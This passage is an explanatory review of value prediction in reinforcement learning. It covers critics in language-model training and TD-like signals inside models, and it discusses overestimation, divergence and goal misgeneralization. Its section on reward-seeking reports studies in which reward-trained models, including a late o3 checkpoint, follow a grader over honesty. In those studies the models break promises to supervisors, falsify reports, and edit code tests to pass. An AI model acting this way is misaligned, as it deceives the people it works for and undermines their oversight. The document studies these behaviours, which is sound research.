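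Open-ended requests have no single correct answer to check responses against, so developers train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers. The value of a partial answer is then the score the reward model is expected to give the finished answer. A critic trained on these scores predicts approval, which may not match correctness.

### Training with and without a critic

OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022, set the pattern for reward training of language models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) recounts how the developers trained it on human demonstrations, built a reward model from human comparisons, and then applied PPO, the actor–critic method that also trained the CoinRun and ForageWorld agents. In PPO, the critic is often a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number. The critic estimates the value after every token, and PPO makes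 a token more likely if the outcome was better than the critic had estimated. Developers normally discard the critic when training ends.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, drops the critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and every token in answer i gets the same credit:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

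If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The group's mean estimates the value at the start of the answer, but it exists only in the training program, and GRPO never trains the network to predict it. GRPO also gives −0.58 to both the sign error in the second paragraph and the sound paragraph before it, because they belong to the same wrong answer, whereas an accurate critic could distinguish them.

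*VinePPO* (2024), by Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues, compared critics' predictions with the average reward from many sampled continuations and found the critics inaccurate. On mathematical reasoning, they were barely better than chance at picking the best of several possible next steps. VinePPO replaced the critic with these averages, which is possible because a program can restart a language model from any point in a text.

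In 2025 researchers at ByteDance traced part of the trouble to how developers set up critics. A critic usually started as a copy of the reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and gave biased estimates for unfinished ones. The usual λ of 0.95 also nearly erased the final reward in long answers, since a TD error 100 tokens ahead keeps only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of its weight. The researchers trained the critic before they began training the actor, and set λ to 1 for the critic. VAPO, a later ByteDance recipe, built on these fixes and scored about 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. A leading recipe without a critic had reached 50% from the same base model. But VAPO also changed several other things, so the ten-point difference does not measure how accurate its critic was.

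Developers have not settled on one approach since. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, observes that modified versions of PPO are still widely used a decade after it appeared. That description covers GRPO, which keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update but doesn't train a critic, so it doesn't show how many developers still train one. Vinitsky also argues that the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark scores. If so, VAPO's lead on one competition is weak evidence about whether critics are worth training.

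Either way, an accurate critic would not show that the model writing the answers holds such an estimate. In PPO the critic is usually a separate network, and GRPO doesn't use one. Evidence about the model itself has to come from its behaviour and its activations.

### A TD signal from next-token training

A language model can also receive rewards in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on a text version of the two-step task. Unlike in the original task, the same choice always had the same result. Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, and a program made random choices in the first seven to give the model some experience to work from.

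The model often learned the best route. A smaller version of Llama, with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, stayed near chance.

Demircan and colleagues then fitted three simple learners to the choices and compared their negative log-likelihoods, where lower means a better fit. Q-learning scored 2,729. The same learner with γ = 0, which counts only immediate reward, scored 2,864. A rule that repeated the model's frequent past choices scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing. On average, Q-learning gave each choice only about 2 or 3% more probability than the learner with γ = 0 did. But only the first choice of a round can distinguish these two learners, because the second ends the round. Both directions earn 0 on the first choice, so a learner with γ = 0 values them equally.

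A later reward affects the model's earlier choice. But the fits don't show that the model learns by temporal difference (TD), because a planner that remembered where each choice led would also favour the route to the larger reward, and the comparison did not include such a planner.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of Llama's 80 layers and compared the activity of the features with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learner. The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD errors, so it accounts for about a third of their variation. Its activity jumped when a reward was unexpected and when the researchers changed the rewards or the connections halfway through a run.

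With so many features to choose from, the best one would correlate to some extent by luck, so the intervention is important. When Demircan and colleagues set this feature to zero before each choice, the model earned significantly less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting it to −10 weakened the match between later layers and both Q-values and TD errors. As a control, they switched off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with TD errors, and the choices did not become less like Q-learning. This control is lenient because a feature unrelated to the task may hardly be active during it. Switching off random features of similar strength would have been a stricter test.

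They found similar signals in two other tasks. In one, Llama read the record of a Q-learning agent crossing a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the agent's next move. It predicted better when the record showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones. Switching off four features whose correlations with the agent's TD errors were at least 0.75 made the predictions worse. These values belonged to the agent in the record, so a model can represent values that don't concern its own success.

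The other task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 named places, arranged in three clusters, and predicted the next place. Its features correlated strongly with the successor representation of the walk and with the TD errors for learning that representation.

Demircan and colleagues stress that Llama acquired these signals from learning to predict the next token. Finding a TD-like signal in a reward-trained model therefore doesn't establish that reward training produced it.

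### Predicting success before the answer begins

The studies of Llama concern rewards described in a prompt. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) instead looked for the value defined at the start of this section, the model's chance of getting its own answer right.

They trained a small two-layer network as a probe on one layer of a language model at a time, using TD learning on answers the model had written. They tested the probe immediately before the answer began. They measured its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

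Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs one group at a time, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The AUC hardly fell even with less than 1% of the inputs left. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", where a neuron is one of the numbers in a layer's output.

Before the answer started, the value neurons' predictions were modest, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. A linear probe on the whole layer reached 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was reached 0.52. Question length alone reached 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the value neurons on both sets of questions. Longer questions tend to be harder, and only the question is available at that point, so much of what the probe detects may be question difficulty. At the end of the answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8, but by then the probe can pick up signs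 in the text that the answer is going wrong.

To test whether the model needs these neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of a reward-trained, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then measured its accuracy on MATH500, 500 competition-style problems on which it normally scores 75.2%. As controls, they zeroed an equal number of neurons chosen at random, by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the size of their weights, or by Wanda, which ranks weights by their size and the strength of the activations they multiply.

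| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Chosen by next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Largest weights | 74.6% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Chosen by Wanda | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |

Such severe damage is a reason to doubt that these neurons only record the model's chance of success. If they did, erasing them might make the model worse at deciding when to give up or check its work, but it should still be able to do algebra. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests that they carry something the model needs for almost any long calculation.

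Xu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by testing the model on factual questions. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, but changed its scores on two sets of factual questions by less than four points. The test is useful, but it covers only layer 2, not layer 5, where the damage was worst. Factual answers are also short, so they may not reveal a small fault that can build up over a page of reasoning.

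They call their intervention results preliminary and name two possible problems. A probe trained on other answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with the few numbers in a layer that are always very large, which language models can depend on heavily whatever they represent. Wanda, which takes the strength of activations into account, did more damage than the other controls, which is consistent with the second problem.

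They also looked for TD errors, using sampled continuations. They split answers into paragraphs, estimated the value at each break, and trained a probe to predict the change across each paragraph. Again, a small share of the neurons was enough to predict it. One neuron in layer 5 peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a logical error. They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, so the result covers large changes and not the gradual progress of most answers.

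At every paragraph break, a program had the model write four versions of the next step and kept the one this second probe scored highest. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking a version at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each version was to be correct. The activations evidently contain information about which step is better. But the program made the selection, so the gain does not show that the model uses this information when it writes without the program.

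Reward training may not be responsible for the value neurons. Xu and colleagues found them in several models with different training histories, including a Llama and a Phi model. They also compared two models trained from the same base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in different reward-training runs, and the value neurons were in the same positions more often than chance would explain. Two runs are unlikely to produce this overlap independently, so both models probably inherited the neurons from the base model, although shared large activations would produce the same overlap. Their main experiments don't include running the probes on Qwen-2.5-7B itself, which would test this directly.

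### Reward as a cause and as an aim

A model can predict whether its answer will be correct without representing reward. Reward-trained models might also represent the *grader*, the program or reward model that scores their answers, and give the answers they predict it will score highly. Safety researchers worry about this because graders make mistakes, and such a model would give wrong answers when it predicts the grader will score them highly.

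In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that reward becomes an agent's aim. Reward acts on an agent from outside, by determining which of its tendencies training strengthens. For example, a reward at the exit produced the corridor agent's three "forward" entries, but nothing in them refers to reward.

Q-learning is proven to converge to the policy with the highest return if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Language models do not meet this condition, because they try only a tiny fraction of the texts they could write. The proof therefore does not show that enough training would make them maximise reward. Training cannot reinforce a way of winning reward that a model never tries. Similarly, a person who expects a drug to be addictive can refuse to try it, and the pleasure it would have brought then never changes what they want.

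Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a model's aim, but there is reason to expect that training might sometimes make it one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader will reward is a strategy that earns high scores under almost any reward. Training also cannot penalise this strategy, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader gives the same answers and earns the same reward as one that follows the developers.

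Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They accept Turner's point that a model can earn high reward without representing a grader. Their definition covers models that want a high score for its own sake and models that want one for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model may skip difficult software tests out of habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

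### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues ran a test on language models much like the reward-change test in the corridor.

They changed what a model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks, that treated a false claim as fact. The documents described what somebody prefers and never showed a model acting on it. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to Python code that builds lists in a single expression, while users prefer explicit loops. A second copy of the model read the reverse. Writing G for the grader, D for the other party, f for a feature of the code and ¬f for its opposite, the measure is

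gap = rate of f when (G wants f, D wants ¬f) − rate of f when (G wants ¬f, D wants f).

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials, the documents described only one party's preference and the models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A model trying to please users would therefore also have changed its code.

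The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a single reward-training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The researchers tested three harmless matters of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as reward training went on, whichever other party the documents set against it. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the gaps changed much less. This is evidence against later versions simply having become better at absorbing documents, since that should have widened every gap. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main tests and uneven in the other two.

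They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
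|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model can falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The late version broke its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards honesty caused the larger change.

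The method also passed a check on models whose tendencies were known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reward training to produce a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats by editing the tests for its code. On one coding feature, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had independently judged that this model's tendency to cheat was weaker. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because gpt-oss-120b did so to begin with.

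These results are good evidence that a belief about reward can drive a model's choices. But a model could produce the same gaps without estimating how much reward is coming, by following a learned rule to match a grader's known preference, much as an agent can head for food without estimating the return. Most of the tasks were also short, so they provide little evidence about whether such a model would plan over a long project to secure a high score.

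According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes probes of the model's internal activations that distinguish training tasks that are easy to exploit from those that are hard to exploit. The distinction became stronger during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. In the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes (single attempts at a task), even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. The Fable result shows that the representation of the grader affected behaviour during training, although a model can be aware of a grader without siding with it.

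The increase found in o3 comes from one training run of one family of models. The first attempt to find it elsewhere was a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), which repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reward training, and found no such effect. Olmo may really be different, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that training on the documents did not work.

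### What would make training favour reward-seeking

One possible theoretical explanation for why results differ between models is that some had more varied training than others. Suppose training reinforces good answers 1,000 times. If all the tasks are of one kind, a habit that works only on that kind is reinforced all 1,000 times. If the tasks are split evenly among 100 kinds, each specialised habit is reinforced about ten times, while working out what the grader wants can be reinforced on every task.

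In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. The variety needed grows by about the same factor with each tenfold drop in the starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reward training. Most arguments about how traits spread have been qualitative, and such measurements would let researchers test them.

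If more varied training favours reward-seeking, current practice makes reward-seeking more likely. Lambert puts the number of training environments for a frontier model at around a million. He also cites estimates that training after the initial next-token stage, including reward training, grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

But varied tasks favour any strategy that works on all of them, including doing what the user asked. Seeking reward and doing what the user asked lead to different behaviour only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user or developer did not want, and there training directly favours the reward-seeker. Flaws in the graders may therefore matter as much as the range of tasks. The model could also learn to pursue something close to reward rather than reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*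 argues that several such motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for high reward in the current episode, and that they carry different risks.

Turner's argument is compatible with the results from o3, because a tendency can appear in a particular run even if training does not necessarily produce it. To test the proposed explanation, researchers could train copies of one base model with equal compute, varying whether the range of tasks is narrow or wide and whether the graders are sound or faulty. They could then give every copy the same invented documents.

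## How do value predictions go wrong in ordinary training?

Any agent, including a language model, can estimate values inaccurately, even if it never leaves its training environment and nobody tries to mislead it. Agents that choose actions by comparing values are the most vulnerable to these errors.

### Taking the largest estimate

Suppose a state offers ten actions, each truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but Q-learning builds its target from the largest one, which averages about 1.54.

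Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.9, the target for an action that leads to this state is too high by 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 on average. If that action is also one of ten worthless actions, with new noise in their estimates, the target one step earlier is too high by 0.9 × (1.39 + 1.54) = 2.63. The error approaches 14 along a long chain of such states, even though every reward is 0.

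Value predictions can be too high even when nothing in the environment is random. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if m actions are equally good and their estimated values are right on average across the actions but not all correct, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the mean squared error. In one example, they fitted a smooth curve for each action to exactly correct values at a few states. The curves were inaccurate between those states, and the highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere.

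Sarsa's target uses the action the agent actually takes, so it doesn't favour overestimates in the same way. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes a simulation with noise added to the values in each target, in which Q-learning converged faster than Sarsa but to values above the optimal ones. More experience reduces this error slowly. For a simple choice among several actions with noisy rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) gives a lower bound on Q-learning's overestimation that shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes.

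Van Hasselt and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns for DQN, the deep version of Q-learning that DeepMind had trained on Atari games. The predictions were too high in all 49 games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as its predicted values rose sharply.

### Double Q-learning and its opposite error

Hado van Hasselt had proposed a remedy in 2010. *Double Q-learning* trains two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, on different experience. One chooses the next action and the other evaluates it:

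target for Q₁ = r + γQ₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, ·).

Selecting by Q₁ still chooses whichever of the ten worthless actions has the most positive error. But Q₂'s error for that action is independent and averages 0, so the target is right on average.

DQN already kept a second network, a copy of the main one refreshed only every 10,000 steps, to hold its targets steady. Double DQN uses the main network to choose the action and this *target network* to evaluate it. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, the change raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%. When the games began from positions that a human had reached, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. Scores fell in some games and halved in Centipede. Still, only the way targets were computed had changed, and the other settings had been chosen for DQN, so the gains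 are good evidence that overestimation had been harming play.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the best action's value when the actions' true values differ. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and the estimates again have noise of standard deviation 1. Taking the larger estimate gives 1.20 on average. With two independent sets of estimates, Q₁ picks the worse action 24% of the time and Q₂'s estimate of the chosen action is unbiased, so the average is 0.76.

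Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, measured both kinds of error on 57 Atari games. Double DQN's target network is an old copy of its main network and shares many of the same errors, so they also trained two estimates that evaluate each other's choices, varying how much structure the two shared.

| Version | What the two estimates share | Error against actual returns | Typical score compared with Double DQN |
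|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | One is an old copy of the other | Too high in 56 games | – |
| Two outputs | All hidden layers | Lower than Double DQN's in 42 games, but usually still too high | 31% higher |
| Two branches | Image-processing layers | Often too low | 32% higher |
| Two networks | No weights | Often too low | 23% higher |

On 11 of the games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each of the two separate networks its own store of experience. The values dropped further and the scores became much worse. Making the estimates independent removes overestimation but also makes each one harder to train.

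As a blunter remedy, many robot-control agents train two critics and take the lower estimate. If both are right on average with independent noise of standard deviation 1, the lower estimate averages 0.56 below the true value. One reason to prefer underestimates is that overestimates are more likely to spread, since training steers an agent toward actions it overrates and away from ones it underrates. But an agent may never try a good action that it underrates. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that an agent with a small actor network often did better with the mean or even the maximum of its two critics.

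### Values that grow without limit

A different failure can occur with no noise and no choice of actions. In the smallest known example, one state leads to another and every reward is 0. A single weight, w, sets both predicted values, which are w for the first state and 2w for the second. The correct weight is 0.

Suppose training updates only the first state. The rule is

w ← w + α(γ × 2w − w).

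A lecture by Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison uses w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The target is 19.8, so w rises to 10.98. This also raises the second state's value from 20 to 21.96, which raises the next target. Each update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates it is above 100,000. w diverges for any γ above ½ and any starting value except 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which works through a similar case, calls the correct answer a "repelling equilibrium".

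Sutton and Barto call the three ingredients of this failure the *deadly triad*, and removing any one of them stops the growth here:

- **Function approximation.** If each state had its own table entry, the first value would move to 0.99 times the second and stay there.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the actual return, which is 0, each update would shrink w by a tenth.
- **Off-policy data**, meaning data that doesn't match the policy whose values the agent is learning. In the full example the second state mostly leads back to itself, so an agent learning from its own visits would update it many times for each update of the first. Those updates pull w down to 0.

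DQN combines all three and still learned to play Atari games. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, looked for divergence in 336 variants of DQN on 57 games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and any estimate above that must be too high.

Values crossed that threshold in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning targets and in about 10% of runs with double Q-learning targets evaluated by a target network. No run's values became infinite. In many runs, they passed a million and later came back below 100, which also happens in the two-state example if training can adjust a second weight. The runs lasted only a tenth as long as DQN's usual training, so they don't rule out later failures.

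Plain Q-learning crossed the threshold in 94% of runs with one-step targets, but in 21% with targets that added up ten actual rewards before using an estimate. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, larger networks crossed it more often under plain Q-learning, although they also played better. Target networks, longer targets and double Q-learning all make divergence less common, but none of them rules it out.

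### Values that no available policy can earn

A network of fixed size can represent only some policies. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier showed in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (2018) that Q-learning can base its value estimates on combinations of actions that none of those policies would take. They call this *delusional bias*.

Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. The agent can advance or stop. Advancing from the fourth state earns 2 and ends the run. Stopping normally ends the run with nothing, but in the first state it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of sending the agent to the fourth. An agent that always advances earns 2.

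But the estimator has only two weights. It uses one of them, θ, to value advancing at 0.8θ in the second state and −θ in the third, while it values stopping at 0 in both. Advancing looks better in the second state only if θ is positive, and in the third only if θ is negative, so the agent can never advance the whole way. The best policy it can represent stops in the first state and advances if it lands in the fourth. That policy earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

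Q-learning fails to find even this policy. When it updates the second state, it assumes that the agent will advance from the third, which requires a negative θ. But raising the value of advancing from the second state pushes θ up. The updates conflict, and if the agent acts at random half the time, θ settles near −0.24. This gives advancing from the fourth state an estimated value of 0.24, while the other weight gives stopping there an estimated value of 0.28. The agent therefore stops one action short of the reward of 2, and its policy earns 0.3.

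Double Q-learning doesn't address this, because the cause is not noise. A larger network can represent more combinations, but any network of fixed size still excludes some. Training for a longer horizon can also produce an agent that does worse over the long run. Lu and colleagues built a case in which training with γ = 0 gives a policy with a higher undiscounted return than training with γ = 1.

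The sign to look for is a mismatch between the actions that earlier targets assumed and the actions the network now prefers. Lu and colleagues' own remedy keeps several values for each action, together with the choices each one assumes, and discards those whose assumptions conflict. It provably finds the best available policy, but it needs a table. Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, adapted the idea to deep networks by adding a penalty to the training loss:

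Σ max(0, Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a*)), summed over the actions a,

where a* is the action that an earlier target assumed. The penalty is zero if the network still ranks a* highest. It improved both ordinary and double Q-learning on a number of Atari games, which Su and colleagues take as evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. The penalty also discourages the network from changing its preferences, though, and that might steady training for other reasons.

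### Errors that spread from a boundary

TD learning can also spread errors when the agent learns only about its own policy. In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict returns for an agent that moved at random through a walled space. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have almost the same coordinates but may have very different values, and a network tends to give them similar values. The resulting errors stayed close to the walls with Monte Carlo training but spread with TD learning, because the wrong values near a wall became targets for the points beside them. In one map, a room with no access to any reward ended up with values that were too high.

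They worked out the effect exactly for a line of squares whose true values are all 0. Suppose the network has a fixed error e at the end of the line, and the agent steps toward that end with probability q and away from it with probability p. At a distance of s squares, TD learning settles on an error of

e × ρˢ, where ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ).

A local error spreads further when training gives more weight to future rewards. With q = 0.6 and p = 0.4, 5% of the error remains ten squares away if γ = 0.9, but 64% remains if γ = 0.99. A Monte Carlo learner would have no error on those squares.

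Researchers can detect this by training a Monte Carlo estimate on the same data and looking for regions where it disagrees with the TD estimate. They can correct it by changing the network's input so that places many steps apart no longer look alike. When Penedones and colleagues did this by hand, using the positions of the walls, TD's errors fell sharply. Inputs learned from the agent's movements, including successor features, helped less. Penedones and colleagues advise learning successor features from complete runs, since learning them by TD would spread errors in the same way.

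### Actions missing from the data

An agent that is still exploring can correct some of its overestimates by trying the action and getting a worse result than it predicted, but an agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings has no way to run that test.

Suppose the recordings of the corridor show only forward steps. The network still outputs a value for waiting in B, but no data constrains it. If that value is 1.3, it exceeds the correct value of 0.9 for stepping forward. Q-learning then gives A a value of 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, and the trained agent walks to B and stays there. The TD error at A is zero because A's value matches the target computed from B's wrong value. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) points out that a low TD error shows only that a critic's predictions match its own targets, which may be wrong. Comparing A's value with the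 recorded return of 0.81 would reveal the error.

Another warning sign is disagreement between several critics trained on the same data. For example, the corridor critics might assign waiting values of 1.3, 0.2 and −0.5. But *CARE-VI* (2026) notes that disagreement cannot reveal an error the critics share.

The usual remedy is to make value estimates deliberately pessimistic. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the estimated values of actions that the data don't contain. *RankQ* (2026) tests how often critics for a block-stacking robot rank successful actions above worse ones. The critic trained by TD learning alone was the least accurate and improved the slowest. Conservative critics did well when the worse actions were random, but less well when they differed only slightly from the successful ones. The paper's own method trains the critic directly on such rankings and did best,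 as expected on a test of ranking.

Correcting a critic after training helps a little. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that groups actions with similar predicted values and adjusts each group's predictions to fit their targets. In one setting, on recordings of a simulated hopping robot, this cut the calibration error by about a fifth. But this error measure again compares the critic's predictions with targets that contain its own estimates.

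### When does a wrong value change a choice?

A large error that is the same for every action can affect an agent's behavior less than a small error in the value of one action. In the corridor, adding 5 to both action values at A doesn't change the agent's choice, because the value of stepping forward (5.81) is still higher than the value of waiting (5.729). Adding 0.1 to the value of waiting alone makes the agent wait.

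DQN played Pong perfectly even though its values were slightly too high. In 2018 experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, some Q-learning agents had values around 1,000, ten times the possible maximum, and still played reasonably well. This suggests that their values ranked actions in roughly the right order. Overall, though, runs with impossible values scored worse.

If a critic overrates every state by the same amount c, each TD error changes by −(1 − γ)c whatever the agent does, so the actor's average direction of learning stays the same. Errors do affect what the actor learns when they differ between the states its actions can lead to.

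Researchers mostly report the average error of recent critics, which can mislead. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares two critics on five real-robot tasks, at moments when the robot was doing badly before a person stepped in. The standard critic overestimated the actual returns by 0.02 to 0.11, while the corrected critic underestimated them by 0.04 to 0.15 and had the larger error on four of the five tasks. This doesn't show that the corrected critic is worse, because the person rescued these runs and the returns were probably higher than the robot's own actions would have produced.

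Another common measure is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. It has the advantage of ignoring any error that is the same in every state. *EVPO* (2026) uses it to track the critic of a language-model agent playing Sokoban, and reports that a noisy critic made the actor learn poorly. But a critic can account for most of the difference between good and bad states and still misestimate the small difference between two actions in the same state.

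*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tests that difference on PPO agents in a simulated trading game whose best strategy is known. At states left out of the critic's training, the test takes the agent's chosen action, which is a number, and creates two alternatives, one 10 higher and one 10 lower. The critic ranks them by the immediate reward plus its estimate of the next state's value, and the test compares this ranking with the true one, calculated from complete simulated runs. In one setting where PPO did poorly, the critic often got the order wrong, so bad ranking is a plausible cause of the poor performance.

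Replacing the critic gives stronger evidence. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which the critic sees only part of the state. The critic overestimated how fast value changes as the visible quantity moves away from its average, with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11. An actor trained with this critic started at the best policy available to it and learned a worse one. When the critic saw the full state, training no longer pushed the actor away from the best policy.

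## Can unfamiliar or hostile situations mislead a value prediction?

A critic that predicts returns almost perfectly during training can be badly wrong afterwards, because the cues it learned to associate with reward may no longer come before reward.

Suppose the corridor's exit had a green door in every training run, and the critic learned to give a high value to any square next to a green door. If the exit door is painted blue after training and a cupboard beside B is painted green, the critic will wrongly predict reward at the cupboard. An opponent who knew this could cause the same error by painting a false green door. A different problem arises if the doors stay the same but the reward sensor breaks and records a 1 whenever the agent waits in B.

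The cupboard and the false door make the prediction wrong because the reward doesn't arrive. If training continues with the broken recorder, the prediction will match the recorded reward, but the agent will never reach the exit. With γ = 0.9, waiting in B forever brings a recorded return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so TD learning will give B a value of 10 and A a value of 9.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

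Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the cupboard problem in CoinRun, the platform game Hilton and colleagues had used to study a critic's features. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, with γ = 0.999. When the researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

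They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what was rewarded in training. To distinguish this from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of a run, τ. One treats the agent as seeking some reward R, and the other treats it as a "device", a fixed set of reactions d:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

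where η is how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A low-scoring agent misgeneralizes its goal if p_agent is higher on average. In a small grid world, a path that led straight to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-seeking agent. A path that wandered until it happened to cross a memorised route had a probability of only 0.07. The sums quickly become too large to compute in complex games, so the label for the CoinRun agent rests on watching what it does. The definition also concerns behaviour alone, and an agent can meet it without representing a goal.

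The researchers compared the critic's value prediction on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The image comparison is better evidence than the maps, which could not rule out some influence from the coin.

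Coins had usually raised the value predicted by Hilton and colleagues' agent, but the coin and the wall always appeared together. Moving the coin separates them.

### The actor and the critic disagree

The researchers then replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, and fell once the agent passed it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, the agent would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. Instead, the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

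So the critic had learned the wall as a stand-in for the reward, while the actor had learned moving right, even though they shared the layers that process the image. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's stand-in a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" because the actor had learned from the critic's estimates, which were tied to the wrong cue.

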